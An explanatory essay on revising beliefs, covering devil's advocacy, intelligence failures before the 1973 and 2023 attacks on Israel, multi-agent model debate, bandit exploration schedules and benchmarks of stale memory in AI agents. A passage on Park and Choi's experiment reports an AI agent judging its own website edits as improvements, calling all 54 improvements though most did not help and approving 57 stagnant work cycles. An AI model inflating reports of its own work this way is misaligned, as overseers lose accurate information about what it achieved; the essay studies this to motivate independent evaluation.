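In the mathematics test, the models had help. They retried only the problems they had got wrong, so they never had the chance to talk themselves out of a right answer. A model that rereads its own work has to decide for itself which answers to change. If its accuracy is a, and on reflection it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, then:

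new accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and on reflection it corrects 20% of its mistakes but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 7, so its accuracy falls to 69%. If someone tells it which answers are wrong, it can revise only those, and its accuracy rises to 76%.

Reflection helps only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, c is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer, and d is the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. At 70% accuracy, c must be more than 2.3 times d. At 90%, it must be more than nine times d. A more accurate model therefore has to be much better at judging its own answers for reflection to help.

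The earlier experiments on AI agents gave similarly mixed results. Reasoning at length nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's resistance to revising its conclusions, but other models tended to become more entrenched as they reasoned without new information.

Reflection can fix errors in how a learner uses the information it already has. A model can find a mistake in a calculation, or find an overlooked explanation that fits the data equally well. Solving the problem again by a different method is a better check than rereading, because the second attempt is less likely to repeat the mistake. But if both methods rely on the same false assumption, they will give the same wrong answer.

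Reflection can also undo unearned confidence, as the colleague's argument about unfair assignments did for the recruiter. A student who guesses that the rule is "increasing by two" and gets three yeses might realise that "any increasing numbers" predicts the same three answers. The yeses then no longer give her guess the support they seemed to, but she can learn that it is wrong only from new evidence, such as a yes to 1, 2, 3.

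## Does an appointed challenger help?

Another person might have thought of the rule the student in the numbers game missed, or might be less attached to her guess. This is why organisations sometimes make disagreement part of a person's job.

The best-known appointed challenger is the devil's advocate. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, traces the role to Pope Sixtus V, who created it in the late sixteenth century to collect every possible argument against making a candidate a saint. In a modern meeting, the group states its preferred plan, one member attacks it regardless of their own opinion, and the group answers the objections or changes the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger must also defend a rival plan. A red team plays the opponent. Its members work apart from the planners, look for a way to defeat the plan or for the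 best case that a belief is false, and report the weaknesses they find.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate seems to be better than no challenge. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 review that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that earlier research found benefits from both techniques, compared with relying on undisputed expert advice.

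Sincere disagreement works even better than an appointed challenger. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that faced a real dissenter with groups that faced someone playing the role. The arguments were identical, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), but the groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In an earlier study by Nemeth's team, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for what they already believed.

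One reason could be that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a colleague objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. When she objects, the odds that the plan is good should fall by a factor of three, before anyone has heard her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection itself doesn't change the odds and only the reasons count. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the role-players did worse even when the group knew they agreed with the position they had to argue. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

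An organisation that already has a dissenter should therefore listen to that person instead of appointing a devil's advocate. Nemeth adds that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, because breaking the majority's unanimity makes it easier for others to think for themselves. If everyone sincerely agrees, though, a devil's advocate may be the best challenger available.

### Challenge by procedure

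An organisation can also require its staff to do a key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it and what could make it false. They then investigate the ones with little support. The recruiter's list should include "the assignments I hand out are a fair test", the assumption that made her twenty projects worthless. But she can't list an assumption she hasn't noticed, so it helps to have an outsider take part.

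Intelligence agencies have also promoted a technique known as the analysis of competing hypotheses:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses and all the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis.
3. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour.
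5. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and list future observations that would support or undermine it.

This technique sounds like a good remedy for confirmation bias, since it supplies the rival hypotheses that Wason's students lacked. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a test of it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training and used the technique, while the other half worked however they liked.

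The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts received twelve facts about him, such as his language, and the share of each tribe that each fact applied to. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| | Used the technique | Worked freely |
|---|---|---|
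| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

(The 100% covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose working Dhami and colleagues could check.)

Guessing would have given 25%. The technique has no step for base rates, which made the results much worse here. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the twelve facts fitted the Acanda tribe about as well as the Conda. The Conda was the better answer only because it was six times as large.

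The trial tested the technique as analysts use it, which isn't quite how its designers intended. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The sample was also so small that it would be hard to rule out a true benefit or harm of 25 percentage points.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment and found that the trained group's were slightly less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) found no support for the claim that the technique improves probability judgements. An older trial with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues describe, did find less confirmation bias among novices who used the technique, but not among people with experience of analysis.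 Dhami and colleagues suggest that agencies look at better-supported alternatives, including considering the opposite.

In an adversarial collaboration, two people who sincerely disagree agree on a test to settle the matter. They state their predictions, choose a method, decide which results would count against each of them, and often ask a neutral third person to run the test. They then report the results together. The recruiter and a doubtful colleague could agree on a fair trial of the next twenty graduates, and on how many strong projects would show that the recruiter was wrong. The loser can still criticize the method, but doing so is more embarrassing after having agreed to it.

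### The Israeli devil's advocate

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur and surprised its intelligence service. The next year, on the recommendation of an investigating committee, Israeli military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true."

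By 2023, the prevailing belief was that Hamas, which controlled Gaza, did not want a war. The army's own inquiry later identified this as a key misconception. DW reports that this belief led decision-makers to avoid actions that might have prevented the 7 October attack.

The devil's advocate unit did challenge the belief. On 21 September 2023, its head sent senior decision-makers in the army and the government a note arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas felt threatened by progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and by signs that the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent another note on 26 September and made the same case that day in a speech at an annual intelligence meeting, then again the next day in a debate before the head of military intelligence. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried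 repeatedly in September to warn* takes these details from a Channel 12 report about a letter he wrote two months after the attack. He had a motive to present his warnings in the best light, but copies of the notes should be easy for an inquiry to find.

A non-commissioned officer known as Sergeant V had more specific evidence. The army had obtained a Hamas plan to invade Israel and called it Jericho Wall. In late September or early October, V emailed senior intelligence officers to warn that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, a lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

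*IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Israeli army dismissed the division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". The officer disputes the blame. According to court papers described in *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (Israel National News, 2026), officers had planned a meeting to challenge the assumptions about Hamas, but they scheduled it for after the holidays and did not invite the non-commissioned officer who had given the warning. Hamas attacked on the last day of the holidays and killed about 1,200 people.

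The army chief later appointed an expert committee, which concluded that the intelligence available that night "could and should have led to an alert", Ynetnews reports. The committee also found that the army had failed to improve its readiness despite the warning, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*.

### Failing to challenge and failing to listen

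In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who contrasts the two surprises. In 1973, many people in military intelligence warned of the danger, but their chief ignored them. In 2023, most of the directorate shared the false belief instead of challenging it, which Bar-Joseph puts down to conformity. Yet the unit officially responsible for challenging such beliefs gave four clear warnings. Having such a unit may even have made others more comfortable conforming, because disagreeing was its job.

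A commander could also discount the unit's disagreement because its job was to disagree. That would have been a fair reason to give little weight to the fact that it objected, but not to ignore its arguments. If the unit did not usually make the same argument four times in a week, the repetition was also informative.

The commanders didn't have to believe the warnings to act on them. Suppose that, if an attack came, reinforcing the border over a holiday would prevent harm worth 100 times the expense. Reinforcement is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%, so a commander who thought the devil's advocate was almost certainly wrong could still have reason to send troops. Asking "what would we do if there were a 5% chance that this is right?" would have been more useful than debating whether Hamas wanted war.

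American officials, who were also surprised by the 1973 war, had a similar idea afterward. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted to build an automatic challenge into American analysis. According to Marchio, Colby's staff interviewed senior managers, and most disliked the proposal. Some expected a devil's advocate to take increasingly extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act. Others asked what a policymaker should do with a dissenting view that the agency did not believe. But a former head of CIA analysis saw some merit in a challenge when the minority view would have very serious consequences if it came true.

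The staff also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the forms of challenge least likely to have much effect. The agencies adopted none of them, though Marchio thinks the attempt encouraged later ones, such as the "red cell" that the CIA's director created after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

It is still unclear how Israel's political leaders treated the unit's notes. The army's committee did not examine how the army dealt with other organisations. Three years after the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

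### When the challengers are copies

Appointing a challenger takes far fewer resources for an AI model than for an army. In multi-agent debate, several models, often all copies of one model, answer the same question, criticise each other's answers and revise their own.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a shared misconception makes all five wrong on 15% of questions, and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority is right only 85% of the time, and adding copies can't raise that further. Discussion doesn't help with the 15% either, because all five models share the misconception, so none of them produces an objection.

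Kim and Torr (2025), citing earlier work by Estornell and Liu, warn in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* that debate between similar models can amplify a mistake instead of correcting it. A little evidence suggests the same happens in people. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person groups in which confirmation bias was stronger when group members started with similar beliefs.

Kim and Torr's method, MoLaCE, is designed to create real differences within a single model. It targets errors caused by leading questions. For example, a user who asks which health risks of the flavouring MSG scientists have proved is likely to get a list of risks, although the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe.

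The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant, such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and the same question with "challenges" in place of "supports". They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads each prompt, and average the differences between the pairs. This gives a direction, v, that roughly represents the slant. While the model writes its answer, they push it along this direction:

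new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards one slant and a negative α towards the other. The right strength differs from question to question, so MoLaCE runs the model at several values of α and combines the results:

P(answer) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(answer)

Here Pᵢ is the probability version i of the model assigns to an answer, and wᵢ is that version's weight, which depends on the question. The weights add up to 1.

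Kim and Torr report that this method consistently reduces the bias and matches or beats debate between copies of one model, with far less computation. It should help when the model has learned the right answer but the wording of the question leads it to give a different one. If the model has learned a false fact, all its versions have learned it too, so the mixture will not correct it.

### An evaluator that checks the results

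An AI challenger may need different evidence more than a different opinion. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly edit a website to get more simulated visitors to sign up. The visitors responded to four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text. After each edit, an evaluator either kept the change or restored the previous version.

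The researchers compared three evaluators, testing each in three runs of six edits. The first accepted the agent's own verdict. The second, a stronger AI model, read the agent's explanation, the complete files and its own past decisions, and had instructions to reject any change without good evidence. The third ignored everything the agent wrote and kept a change only if sign-ups rose. The agent could not access the sign-up records.

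The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits were improvements, but 56% of them did not increase sign-ups. In one run, its first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing touches, while sign-ups fell to 91.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful edits kept | Helpful edits kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
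| Stronger model reading the agent's work | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The evaluator in the bottom row has a perfect record by definition, because it used the same number that defined success. The stronger model, in the row above, was independent of the agent and suitably critical, but it kept 4 of 10 unhelpful edits and 5 of 8 helpful ones, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Its reasons were sensible, but it had no way to know how these visitors would react.

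The same model made no mistakes on another task, where success meant meeting five requirements that it could check by reading the page. So the problem was the missing evidence, and a more capable critic with the same files would probably have struggled too.

An evaluator needs both evidence and the power to act on it. In an early version of the experiment, the website kept even the edits that the evaluator rejected, and final sign-ups did not clearly differ between the evaluators. The Israeli unit was similarly limited. It could write to every senior decision-maker but couldn't send soldiers to the border. Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether each edit had passed, without the sign-up figures. Final sign-ups averaged 110, close to the 113 with full feedback, which suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking bad edits.

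This was a small pilot with one agent and invented visitors. If those visitors had liked testimonials, the stronger model might have looked much wiser. Park and Choi reply that in real online experiments, too, most ideas that experts find plausible have no effect or do harm. They had seen a similar failure in a real web service, where an agent judged its own work for six weeks. It approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups and other results stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation but recorded it as new analysis, which counted as progress.

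To be effective, a challenger needs independence from whoever holds the belief, access to evidence that person hasn't used, and the power to change what happens next. A colleague whom the recruiter invites to criticise her hiring policy once a year may have only the independence. If he can also assign ordinary work to a few graduates from the college, he can find out whether she is wrong. She can't ignore the result if the company has agreed in advance to resume hiring from the college when those graduates do well.

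Choosing which evidence to use also involves an assumption. One of the agent's edits removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose. The evaluator that measured only sign-ups counted this as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would bring in unverified accounts. Park and Choi propose that agents should also regularly list their deepest assumptions, state an alternative to each and justify keeping the original. They have not yet tested whether this machine version of a key assumptions check works.

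## Which assumptions should be re-tested, and how often?

Recruiters and AI agents that list their assumptions will soon have more than they can test. A recruiter who gives a neglected college a fair trial has to pass over candidates who look better, and an agent that rechecks a fact uses steps it could have used on its task.

### When nothing changes

The simplest precaution is to keep trying every option occasionally. Suppose one option succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. A learner that gives 5% of its trials to the worse option loses an average of 0.2 successes on each of those trials, which adds up to 100 successes over 10,000 trials and 1,000 over 100,000. The loss keeps growing in proportion to the total number of trials, even though the first few hundred tests of the worse option were enough to show that it was worse.

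In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that far fewer tests are enough if the options clearly differ. In the long run, the best schedule tests the worse option about this often:

number of tests = ln(number of trials) / divergence

The divergence is the measure of misfit that determined which of two wrong hypotheses the recruiter would settle on. It is about 0.087 between success rates of 50% and 70%. The learner therefore needs about 106 tests in 10,000 trials and 132 in 100,000, so ten times as many trials require only 26 more tests.

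A wrong rejection does ten times as much harm if it lasts ten times as long. But 26 more tests make it roughly ten times less likely that an option with a 70% success rate has a 50% record through bad luck, so the expected harm stays about the same.

### When the world changes

That schedule works badly if the options can change. By trial 100,000, the learner goes about 8,700 trials between tests of the worse option. If that option now improves to 90%, the learner needs another 132 tests before the option's overall record reaches 70%. On the same schedule, it would finish those tests around trial ten billion.

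Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. More data make an estimate less noisy, but old data may describe a world that no longer exists. Their solution is to discard everything and start again at fixed intervals:

steps between restarts = (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), rounded up

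K is the number of options, and T is the number of steps. V is the total change, found by adding up the largest change in any option's average reward at each step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a success rate that jumps from 20% to 70% adds 0.5 to V.

With two options, 10,000 steps and a V of 10 (20 such jumps), the learner should restart every 112 steps. If V is 80, it should restart every 28 steps. Between restarts, it also makes about 8% of its choices completely at random in the first case and 17% in the second.

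The two-thirds power comes from balancing two losses. If the learner restarts every n steps, it loses roughly √n to relearning each time, and over T/n restarts this adds up to T/√n. Change adds a loss of up to about n × V, because a change can mislead the learner until the next restart. The total loss is smallest when n is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3).

The rule protects against the worst case, so 112 is only a rough guide for any particular problem. A more serious difficulty is that the learner has to know V in advance. The recruiter would have to know how much the colleges will change over the next ten years. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) makes a similar point about its own measure of change, which nobody can use to set the restart period because its value is known only after the run.

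A learner can also forget without abrupt restarts. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that a learner does about equally well, in the worst case, if it uses only recent results or gradually discounts old ones. The paper's learners favour options with little data, so a neglected option becomes attractive again as its old results fade. The recruiter's constant learning rate has no such effect, so her rating of 3 stayed at 3.

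### What is a check worth?

A restart discards good knowledge along with bad. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) instead has an AI agent decide which individual facts to recheck.

Suppose the agent has a note about a shortcut. If the path is still open, using the note gains g = 2 steps. If the path has closed, using it loses ℓ = 8 steps. The agent's suspicion, q, is the probability it gives to the note being out of date. On average, using the note is worth (1 − q)g − qℓ, and ignoring it is worth nothing. An agent that knew the truth would use the note only when the path was open, which is worth (1 − q)g. The value of finding out is the difference between this and the better of the other two:

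value of a check = min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

When the suspicion q is 5%, a check is worth 0.4 steps. The value peaks at 1.6 steps when q is 20% and falls to 0.2 when q is 90%, because at that point the agent should stop using the note without checking it. ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent is likely to use the note while the answer stays useful, then divides by how much of the budget the check would use. It runs the available check with the highest result if that result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget is tight.

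Suspicion grows with time. For one group of facts in the experiment, a true fact has about a 0.4% chance per step of becoming false, and a false one has a 0.6% chance of becoming true again. If a check has just confirmed such a fact, then t steps later:

q = 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.01t))

That is 25% after 100 steps, and it levels off at 40%. The agent also gets a check without making a separate trip whenever its work takes it past the relevant place.

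Wu and colleagues gave an agent 26 facts about a simulated world, which then changed without notice over 2,000 steps. The table compares ways of choosing checks when the agent can take at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps.

| How the agent chose its checks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| At random | 60.8% |
| On a fixed rotation | 61.4% |
| Eagerly: the most doubtful fact, whenever the limit allowed | 61.9% |
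| ERRAND | 71.9% |

ERRAND led eager checking by 10.0 points. Without a limit, ERRAND stopped checking on its own after spending 11.0% of its steps on checks, while the eager agent spent 70.7% and still did worse (67.4% against 71.4%).

One fact in the simulation, the type of fuse an item needed, changed at step 641. The eager agent, which had checked the fuse type at step 503, used the old value at step 720 and failed. ERRAND's agent saw the new value at step 690, while it was nearby checking something else.

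These results come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a scripted world whose facts flipped back and forth in the way ERRAND's formula assumes. With an even smaller model, the lead shrank to 2.1 points.

### Beliefs that nobody doubts

The formula gives almost no value to checking a belief the learner is nearly certain of. That is sensible if the certainty is justified, but the learner would be just as certain of an entrenched error.

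Suppose that acting on the recruiter's belief that the college's graduates are weak loses her 10 units per decision if the belief is false and saves her 5 if it is true. At her original 80% confidence, q is 20% and a check is worth 2 units. After twenty unfair projects she is 98% sure, and the same check is worth 0.2. If a fair trial takes 1 unit to run, it was worth running at first but no longer seems to be, so the misleading evidence has led her to skip the test that would have exposed it.

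It helps to count all the decisions that depend on the belief. With twenty decisions ahead of her, the check is worth 4 units at 98% certainty but only 0.02 at 99.99%. Capping certainty at 99%, as the memory system BeliefMem does, would fix this. The check would then be worth 2 units, and she would rank her firmest beliefs by how much depends on them.

ERRAND's experiments don't cover this problem, because every fact was true when the agent received it. The agent's growing suspicion would still help somewhat, since it applies to all facts, however certain the agent once was. But the suspicion grows at a rate that depends on how often facts are assumed to change, and a recruiter who thinks colleges never change would set that rate at zero. Apparent confirmations also reset the suspicion. Every disappointing project from her unfair assignments would count as a fresh check, so a belief that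 keeps producing its own evidence would always look recently verified. Only a test that could have gone against the belief should reset the suspicion.

Age is also a poor guide to which assumptions to re-test first. When Wu and colleagues had ERRAND rank facts by age alone, success fell by 6.6 points.

A fixed rotation or a random audit would reach the recruiter's belief regardless of her confidence. If she has fifty assumptions and tests one a month, a rotation covers them all in fifty months, while drawing at random from all fifty each month would miss about 36% of them in that time. In the simulation, both methods did about ten points better than no checks and about ten points worse than ERRAND, so choosing every check this way would be wasteful.

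I still expect a few random audits to be worthwhile, because they show how far the learner can trust its own certainty. Suppose the recruiter audits 30 randomly chosen beliefs that she holds with 98% confidence, and 6 turn out to be false. She now has reason to treat her other 98% beliefs as about 80% likely to be true, which makes checking each of them ten times as valuable. ERRAND depends heavily on accurate suspicion. Replacing it with a badly calibrated version lowered performance by 13.0 points, more than any other change Wu and colleagues tried, and left the agent doing slightly worse than the one that checked at random. None of the policies in their main comparison reserves any of its budget for random audits.

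### Prohibitions that agents don't recheck

AI agents seem to neglect to check beliefs that look settled. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. One note warned that a certain kind of discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, and any agent that looked up the note's source would see it.

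The six models in the main experiment, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up that source only about 20% of the time, so 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When the note left out the bad result and the prohibition, they looked up the source 67% of the time.

The agents readily followed the correction once they saw it. Those that found the newer record on their own followed it in all 32 of their decisions. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show agents the right record, the share of decisions that followed it rose by 74.0 percentage points. In a repeat with ten other models, the gain was 62.0 points.

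The agents gave the warning low priority but didn't avoid it altogether. With four lookups instead of two, they checked it 88.7% of the time, more often than chance.

Nakayashiki then tried simple instructions in a version with three prohibitions, one of them outdated. Telling agents to check the oldest notes made no difference, and neither did showing the date of the latest record on each topic. Telling them to prefer notes that limit one of the actions under consideration raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150.

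The hot stove effect suggests this rule would work elsewhere. People who obey an outdated prohibition don't discover the problem the way they would if they followed an outdated recommendation. An organisation with a limited budget for re-testing should therefore start with the assumptions that stop it from trying things.

The rule identifies prohibitions that matter to the decision, whether or not they are outdated. It looked more precise than it is in the experiment because the outdated prohibition applied to the most tempting action. When agents had only one lookup, those following the rule checked the outdated prohibition 43.7% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from picking one of the three prohibitions at random.

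### When new information should trigger a check

A learner can also recheck old beliefs whenever something related changes, but only if it notices the connection. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 stories in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg.

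The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When the old and new remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly. If the question assumed the old belief, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", its answer challenged that belief only 30% of the time. Newer results are better. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, without special help, on an adapted version of the harder stories.

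A memory system can store new information without marking the old notes it affects for an update. When new information arrived, one system that Chao and colleagues examined recalled the relevant old note among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

Their prototype, CUPMem, identifies which older notes each new piece of information might affect, including notes on other subjects. It then keeps, replaces or retires each of those notes, or marks it as uncertain. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini (2024), this raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *PACMI* (2026) similarly proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that retiring one triggers a review of those that depend on it. If the recruiter learned that her assignments were unfair, she could use such a record to find everything she had concluded from them.

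These reviews take a lot of computation. On a set of the harder STALE stories, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE, which reviews an agent's memory only when the agent returns to a task, scored 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as much text as TRACE.

Even after a check has corrected a belief, the old version can still cause errors if it stays on file. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replace earlier ones. When one statement was an obsolete version of the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. The obsolete statements were often true in the real world and the replacements invented, so the models may have been relying on general knowledge rather than on the old statement. Still, it seems wise to remove an outdated belief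 from use, or label it clearly, while keeping a record that someone once held it.

How well a system does this depends heavily on the model that manages its memory. In one *StaleBench* (2026) test, the memories supplied to the agent contradicted each other 65.3% of the time when a smaller model managed them and 2.7% when a larger one did. Agents may also fail to use a memory that is correct and current. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where they had retrieved it.

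Dates help only if they are right. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models with an outdated note and an authoritative current source, such as a calendar. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note, but it did so in up to 100% of cases when the researchers made the note look newer and more plausible. Trusting the newer record is normally sensible, but it becomes dangerous when a system copies an old belief into a new file and gives it today's date.

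### Starting again without losing the evidence

A learner can reset its conclusions and keep its records. This is a known technique in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network usually trains repeatedly on stored experiences. Early in training it has few experiences, so it can fit them too closely and then learn poorly from later ones. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experiences. Performance drops after each reset and relearning takes computation, but the network then learns from a broader range of experience than it had early in training.

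The human equivalent is to put aside one's opinion and reread the original notes. This would help the woman who recorded a friendly dog as dangerous, if she had written down what the dog did. It would do little for the recruiter, because her records are misleading. If she reset her confidence to 50% and went through the same twenty projects, she would end up at 93%.

Wiping the records too can do little harm or a great deal, depending on what else the learner can consult. Xiong and colleagues studied agents that left a team and came back after their teammates had changed the plan. On one test, agents that returned with an empty memory answered more than 96% of questions correctly. On the adapted STALE stories, they scored between 9% and 16%, because much of what they needed was in the memory they had lost. TRACE, which determines item by item what a returning agent may still use, scored between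 52% and 89% on those stories.

### Dates and warning signs

An organisation can review its assumptions on a fixed schedule or when events chosen in advance occur. A schedule is easy to enforce, but its interval depends on a guess about how fast things change. In a second simulated world, Wu and colleagues tested a schedule based on published estimates of how long different kinds of fact stay true. When facts changed slowly, the schedule achieved 68.3% success, close to ERRAND's 69.7%. When they changed ten times as fast, its success rate fell to 46.7%, while ERRAND's was 67.5%.

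In assumption-based planning, a method developed at the American research organisation RAND, planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and would force it to change if they did. For each one they choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would suggest the assumption is failing. They also look for ways to keep the assumption true and to limit the damage if it fails.

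Choosing signposts early leaves less room to explain them away later. Suppose Israeli commanders had agreed on a list of observations that would mean Hamas was preparing to carry out Jericho Wall. Sergeant V could then have reported that items on the list had occurred, and that report would have been harder to dismiss as imaginary. But the commanders would still have had to list the right observations, which is difficult for people who don't expect an attack.

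Signposts and scheduled reviews work well together. If an assumption is equally likely to fail at any time, a yearly review finds the failure six months later on average. Suppose signposts reveal 70% of failures immediately and miss the rest. Adding a yearly review would catch the other 30%, and the average delay across all failures would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months.

The review matters most for assumptions that were false from the start, since there may never be an event that reveals the error. It also has to produce new evidence. Suppose a recruiter has stopped hiring from a college and chooses as her signpost three strong projects from its next ten graduates. She could wait forever, because she won't see their work unless she hires them. Her yearly review should include hiring some of the college's graduates.

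## Can an assumption be challenged too much?

If the recruiter is right about the college, her yearly review makes her pass over better candidates and teaches her nothing new. A learner can also lose a true belief by giving a challenge too much weight. One philosophical argument even seems to show that anyone who knows something should ignore all evidence against it.

### The dogmatism paradox

*The Toxin and the Dogmatist* recounts that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented this argument in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and that Gilbert Harman discussed it in print the following year. If the recruiter knows that a claim is true, she can work out in advance that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against something true. It seems sensible to ignore evidence that one knows to be misleading, so she can ignore whatever later seems to count against the claim.

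Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a claim is true, which is odds of 19 to 1. They are then also 95% sure that any evidence against it would be misleading. Now they see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Their odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so they should be only 66% sure that the claim is true and that this evidence is misleading. They therefore can't use their earlier 95% confidence to dismiss the evidence.

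Kelly adds in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that a dogmatist's beliefs would depend on the order in which evidence arrived. If two equally reliable experts disagree, the dogmatist believes whichever one they visited first, even if they chose that expert only because the office was nearer.

Harman's reply deals with evidence that has already arrived, so the recruiter might still ask why she should look for more. If looking takes no time or money and she will weigh what she finds correctly, it can't make her decisions worse on average. But the friend who begged Peirce not to read a newspaper said that Peirce was no expert on economics and might fall for a bad argument. That is a better reason for not looking, and it applies to any learner that is easily persuaded by bad arguments.

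### Fair criticism, unfairly distributed

People usually examine evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them, and Kelly argues that this can be reasonable. In one example, Socrates argues that the soul is immortal, and Cebes, who doesn't believe it, suspects a hidden flaw. If Cebes rejects the argument only because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is a dogmatist. If his suspicion makes him read more carefully and he finds a real flaw, his reason for rejecting the argument is as good as anyone's.

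A series of such justified rejections can still produce a biased result. Suppose the recruiter reads ten studies that support her view of the college and ten that oppose it, and five in each group have a serious flaw. She reads the opposing studies closely and finds four of the five flawed ones. She skims the supporting studies and finds only one. She is right to discard all five, but she is left with nine studies in favour and six against. If each supporting study multiplies the odds she gives her view by 1.5 and each opposing study divides them by 1.5, those odds rise by a factor of 3.4, even though the sound studies are evenly split.

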